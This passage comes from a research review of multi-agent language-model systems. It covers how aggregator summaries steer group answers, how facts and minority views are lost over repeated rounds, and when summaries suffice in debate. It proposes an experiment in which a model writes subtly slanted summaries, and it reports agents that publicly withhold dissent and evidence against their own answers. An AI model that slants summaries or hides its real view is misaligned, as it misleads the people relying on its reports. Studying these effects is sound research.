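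In one of those comparisons, a study of ransomware risk, the model panels differed systematically from the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz traced this to an ambiguity in the question, and the difference went away once they clarified it. Every panelist had read the same ambiguous wording, so averaging their estimates could not remove the error. An ambiguous summary that all the agents read could mislead them in the same way.

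### Changing what the summary contains

Madaan and colleagues came closer to testing the summary itself because they varied what Parallel-Distill-Refine passes from one round to the next. The runs below started from 16 drafts and used the largest thinking budget in the study.

| Accuracy (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIME 2025 | o3-mini, AIME 2024 | o3-mini, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
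| Written summary of all drafts | 88.8 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| Two best drafts, chosen anew for each new draft | 90.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 77.9 |
| Two best drafts, the same for all | 87.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 75.4 |
| Two random drafts | 88.1 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 72.1 |

The type of summary changed accuracy by about 3 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, the difference was 8 points for Gemini and 11 for o3-mini, with the written summary doing best. Those are large effects, given that the model, the question and the number of drafts stayed the same. However, a written summary can draw on all 16 first-round drafts, while the other versions carry over only two at a time. Much of its advantage may therefore come from passing on more information, regardless of how the summary slants it.

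In a second test, Madaan and colleagues controlled which drafts were passed to the next round. They used the known answers to pass on only correct drafts when there were any, or only incorrect ones, and compared both with a random choice. Compared with the random choice, correct drafts raised accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it sharply. The drop was larger for o3-mini than for Gemini, and the researchers take this as a sign that Gemini is better at checking the drafts it is given.

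This is good evidence that models give a lot of weight to the text they receive, even though the prompt tells them to treat it as unverified. In the model's terms, a is large. The test doesn't measure b, because the researchers picked the drafts, so no aggregator could favour one side. Complete wrong solutions are also a much stronger influence than a summary that slightly favours one side.

Madaan and colleagues suspect that summaries can reinforce an error over several rounds, a problem they call summary drift. On one of the four hard problems they examined closely, Gemini succeeded in 1 run out of 16 with the shorter loop and in none with the longer one. They suggest that the summary gave too much weight to a wrong pattern and that later rounds built on it. The theory would predict such accumulation, but a difference of one run is not evidence for it.

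Training the agents that read the summary can also improve the loop. The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems and trained it further, partly on finishing solutions from material distilled from earlier drafts. Its accuracy with Parallel-Distill-Refine rose from 75.8% to 80.8% on AIME 2024 and from 65.8% to 70.4% on AIME 2025. It gained only about two points when reasoning in one long chain, so most of the improvement seems specific to working from earlier drafts.

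### Same answers, different summaries

To isolate the summary's effect, an experimenter has to keep the agents' first answers fixed and change only the summary. The experimenter collects first answers from many groups, on questions with two plausible options, and prepares four summaries of equal length for each group's answers. A program writes the first, which gives a count of the answers and quotes one reason from each agent. A model writes the second with ordinary instructions, and the third and fourth with instructions to slightly favour opposite options without stating anything false. Fresh copies of the same agents then read one of the four summaries, along with their own first answers, and revise.

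The difference between the revised answers that follow the ordinary summary and those that follow the program's version measures how far the aggregator steers the group without being asked to. To measure how far it could steer the group, compare the answers that follow the two slanted versions. Some groups should also get the same summary twice, to show how much the revised answers vary by chance.

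The experiment can estimate a and b separately. Another model could read each summary, without the answers, and estimate the group's mean opinion. If its estimates for the two slanted summaries are 0.55 and 0.45, and the agents who read those summaries end up 0.05 apart, the agents gave the summary a weight of 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. The estimating model's own lean cancels out as long as it shifts both estimates equally. For the ordinary summary, the gap between the estimate and the true mean shows the aggregator's lean. The program's version can be used to check the estimating model.

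Changing the aggregator's model while keeping the same agents would show whether the final answer's leaning comes from the aggregator or the agents. If groups of Qwen agents reach answers closer to Llama's solo answer when Llama writes the summaries, the aggregator is steering them. If they reach the same answer with either aggregator, the leaning comes from the agents.

Running the loop for ten rounds would test whether a slant builds up. In some groups every summary would favour the same option, and in others only the first would. With a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and agents that have no attachment to their first answers, the slanted view's share should reach 40% if every summary is slanted and stay at 5% if only the first is. If the share levels off at 15% or 20% when every summary is slanted, the agents are holding on to their first answers, or the aggregator is changing its view.

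Detecting the summary's effect after a single round would take a large sample. If the two slanted summaries favour views of 0.9 and 0.1, the groups should differ by 0.04 after one round. With five agents per group choosing between two options at even odds, that difference would reach three standard errors with about 560 groups for each summary. After ten rounds, the expected difference is 0.32, and a few dozen groups for each summary would be enough, even if every group ended up unanimous.

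## What facts and disagreements survive repeated summarizing

An opinion expressed as a number leaves out the reasons for it. Suppose ten facts bear on whether a city should close a street to cars, six for and four against, and an agent's opinion is the share of the facts it remembers that favour closing, initially 0.6. If it later remembers only three facts for and two against, its opinion is still 0.6, so DeGroot's rule and similar rules don't capture the loss. But one new fact against closing would now move its opinion to 0.50, rather than the 0.55 it would have reached if it had remembered all ten. The counting model and Okawa's magnet model have the same limitation, because they record only which answer each agent gives.

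Sociologists have built models that track the reasons behind people's opinions. In Mäs and Flache's *Differentiation without Distancing* (2013), people influence one another by exchanging arguments. Because they talk mainly with like-minded people, the arguments they hear push them further in the direction they already lean, and a group can split into two camps. Averaging opinions can't produce this, because it never moves an opinion outside the starting range.

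### Facts dealt out among agents

Wan and colleagues tracked individual facts from 710 moral dilemmas on a Reddit forum, all of which had divided human judges, and from 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 broke each case into about 12 to 16 facts and marked about eight as critical, meaning that leaving one out could change the judgment. It then made four overlapping selections of five or six facts. Each agent received one selection and a side, yes or no, and wrote a post mentioning all its facts. In each of three rounds, each agent read its own last post and its neighbours' posts and wrote a new paragraph. The prompt included an instruction to keep known facts as far as possible but didn't list them again.

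| Critical facts that some agent still mentioned after round 3 (%) | Ethics, fully connected | Ethics, chain | News, fully connected | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

Agents in a tree, the third topology, kept about as much as agents in a chain. Topology mattered only for GPT-4.1, whose fully connected groups still had 66% of the critical news facts after one round, 44% after two and 32% after three. At that average rate of loss, about 2% would remain after ten rounds, compared with 33% for Qwen, but three rounds are too few to tell whether the loss levels off.

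Individual agents' scores fell even further, by 61 to 85 points, but this drop can overstate how many facts they lost, because an agent's score also falls when it picks up a fact from another agent. The score is the number of assigned facts an agent still mentions, divided by the number of facts it was assigned or now mentions. An agent that kept all six of its facts and added three new ones would score only 67%.

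One published discussion concerns a woman whose boyfriend hasn't renewed his passport. She plans to stop reminding him and, if necessary, go on their holiday alone. One agent's first post covered six facts, including the date the passport expired. Its last post covered three, one of them from another agent, and didn't mention the passport. The agent had also moved most of the way to the majority's side.

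### What the missing facts change

The facts that survived were more general than those that disappeared, scoring 2.73 versus 2.33 on a five-point abstraction scale. GPT-5 also judged whether the surviving facts would give a reader a seriously wrong picture of the case. The share it judged misleading rose from 31% after the first round to 65% after the third for the ethics cases, and from 34% to 58% for the news cases.

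Wan and colleagues tested whether discussion also led to wrong judgments, using dilemmas on which people agreed and which a single model had judged correctly from the full story. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of them. This is weak evidence that missing facts caused the errors, because the agents had started with assigned sides and because random variation could only lower accuracy on cases the single model had got right.

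The group's final majority matched the base model's own answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, topology and type of case. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that groups return to the model's prior leaning, but a group that had pooled its facts well would also have matched the base model, which answered after reading the whole background. The experiments that varied the starting opinions are better evidence for such a leaning.

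Missing facts may also make a group easier to mislead. In GPT-4.1 discussions of the news, one agent received a false claim as its evidence, and 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained it. GPT-4.1 had recognized all of these claims as false when it could read the original article. Only 12.6% of the groups that took up the claim early had dropped it by the end. Fewer critical facts also survived, with 19.3% left after three rounds, compared with 32.2% in normal news discussions. The paper instead uses 46.5% for this comparison, which is its figure for ethics discussions.

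### Collapse or editing?

No aggregator was involved, so the loss came from agents rewriting their own positions, and rewriting alone explains some of it. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their news posts three times without reading anyone else's, the share of critical facts in the posts fell by 19.2 percentage points, compared with 67.8 in discussion. This is the study's best control, and it indicates that reading other agents' posts was the larger cause.

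A lack of space could still explain the lost facts, though. An agent revising alone only has to fit its own five or six facts into a paragraph, while an agent in a discussion also has to respond to its peers. Wan and colleagues didn't compare posts of equal length. They did find that GPT-4.1 summarized news articles in 87 words on average, against 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini, which may be part of why it lost the most. In the passport example, however, the agent's last post was longer than its first, at roughly 200 words against 165. It had filled the space with remarks on how its view was shifting.

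Dropping a fact can also be good editing, and the agents did keep critical facts more often than others. In GPT-4.1's news discussions, 32% of the critical facts survived, while the published averages imply that only about 8% of the others did. It is less certain that the critical facts were needed. When human annotators chose which of two facts was critical, their choice matched GPT-5's 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate useful compression from harmful loss.

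Telling agents to be stubborn or open-minded hardly affected how many facts survived, although stubborn agents kept disagreeing for longer. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical news facts, while groups that mixed three GPT versions kept 35.7%. Most of the improvement probably comes from including two models that drop fewer facts, because fully connected groups using only one of the three models kept 56% on average. The paper attributes the improvement to the diversity of models.

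### Summaries of summaries

Information theory explains why repeated rewriting is riskier than a single summary. Let Z be a fact confirmed in round k, and σ(t) the summary after round t. If each summary is written from the previous one, and nothing later brings the fact back, then

I(Z; σ(k)) ≥ I(Z; σ(k + 1)) ≥ I(Z; σ(k + 2)) ≥ …,

where I measures how much a summary reveals about the fact. Rewriting can preserve that information or lose it, but can't restore it. *ConCise* (2026) uses this argument to justify notes that a system only adds to and never rewrites. The loss needn't be gradual either. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a model that kept rewriting its accumulated notes until one rewrite suddenly erased much of their detail.

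The best measurement comes from Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, which keeps the length of the notes fixed. Eight agents took turns at a small text game with hidden rules, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough for a person to state all the rules. In one version, the writer saw only the previous note and its own game. In another, it could read the record of every earlier game.

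On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost the most, agents averaged 1.65 points out of 5 with notes based on earlier notes, and 3.47 with notes based on the full record. A single agent that remembered everything scored 4.24, so writing from the record recovered 70% of the loss. It recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Choosing the worst games probably exaggerates the benefit, but across all 56 games, writing from the record still recovered about 61% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol. Asking the writer to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed and ruled out barely helped.

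The notes lost information differently from the posts in Wan and colleagues' discussions. A rule that was correct in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Working out a rule often took observations from several games, and earlier writers had left those out because they didn't yet know what the observations meant.

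### Minority views

Even a single summary can under-represent minority positions. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 18 models summarized the opinions of 300 people on each of ten public questions, and their summaries tended to do this. A small model trained on human ratings scored the summaries, and its scores correlate only moderately with those ratings, at about 0.48. The study did not test summaries of summaries. In a loop, agents would revise their positions after reading the first summary, so the next summary might start from an even smaller minority.

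Some disagreement never reaches the summary because agents keep it to themselves. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, record two things for each agent, its public statement and the answer it gives when told that nobody will see it. In their model, a group with a wrong majority can recover only if agents withhold their dissent less often than

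correction / (correction + internalization).

Correction is the net rate at which agents that notice disagreement move to the right answer. Internalization is how often an agent that goes along with the majority also privately adopts the majority's answer. With a correction rate of 0.6 and an internalization rate of 0.5, the limit is 55%. In tests on nine models, discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit. Models that reason before answering often voiced their dissent, but they also internalized the majority's answer more often and withheld evidence against their own answer. An aggregator can't report dissent or evidence that no agent states.

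### Conversations without a topic

Ideas can also narrow when agents have no facts to preserve. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk with no task or topic. The longest conversations ran for 1,000 rounds, with five models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents kept using new words, but embeddings showed that the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving away from where it began. The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.19, on a scale where zero means the same meaning. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved 0.14 further from their starting points than the models' conversations did.

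None of the thirteen kinds of change tested, including higher temperatures, mixed models and larger groups, reliably widened the range of ideas. Training a model for diversity made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one filled with different nonsense. Most of these tests used three conversations per model and setting, so they could have missed a moderate improvement.

This is good evidence that long conversations settle into a limited range, much as repeatedly rewritten texts drift towards attractors. It is weaker evidence that ideas disappear, because a conversation can stay close to its starting point without losing any, and the more direct measure of variety fell by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single model talking to itself levelled off similarly, so the exchange between agents may not be the cause.

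### When a summary is enough

On benchmark questions, agents seem to lose little accuracy when they exchange summaries. An early example is *GroupDebate* (2024), which split GPT-3.5 agents into small groups that debated internally and shared only summaries with other groups. It used up to 51.7% fewer tokens than ordinary debate and improved accuracy by as much as 25% on MMLU. The ordinary debate also used summaries, to stay within GPT-3.5's input limit, so the comparison doesn't show that summaries are as good as transcripts. GroupDebate's agents read the full answers of their own group, so they may have gained from relying less on summaries.

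Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, compared debates that used a summary after each round with debates that used the full transcript. Three agents debated for five rounds, using four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and three benchmarks of mathematics and science questions. The summarized debates scored 0.3 to 2.6 points higher in all 12 comparisons and used about 70% fewer input tokens, but took about 6% longer because writing the summaries added time.

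However, the transcripts were at a disadvantage, because at least one model's transcript no longer fit into its input by the fifth round and the researchers cut it short. The paper also gives two accuracies, 46.8% and 76.3%, for what looks like the same test of a third method, which stores the debate as an image, and it doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is therefore better evidence that summaries do little harm on such questions than that they help.

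These results are consistent with the heavy losses in Wan and colleagues' discussions because the tasks differ. A maths problem has one answer that an agent can check, and the agents reread the whole problem every round, so if the summary omits a number, they can take it from the question. A contested issue may depend on a dozen facts and qualifications, and in Wan and colleagues' discussions, a fact that dropped out of every post was permanently lost.

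Groups of agents can still miss an answer that is checkable. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 problems, each with a single right answer that agents could find only by pooling what they knew. In one, a town must evacuate, and the facts everyone knows favour the wrong route. Across 15 models, groups got 30.1% of the problems right, while single agents with all the facts got 80.7%. Many of the decisive facts never came up in the discussion, so even a perfect summary would have left them out.

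The most important factor is whether the agents can still find the facts they need outside the summary. For a contested issue, a designer could put the original facts into every prompt, or at least let the aggregator read them each time it writes. Wan and colleagues didn't test this, but Liu's results suggest that it would prevent much of the loss if the model can summarize a long record well.
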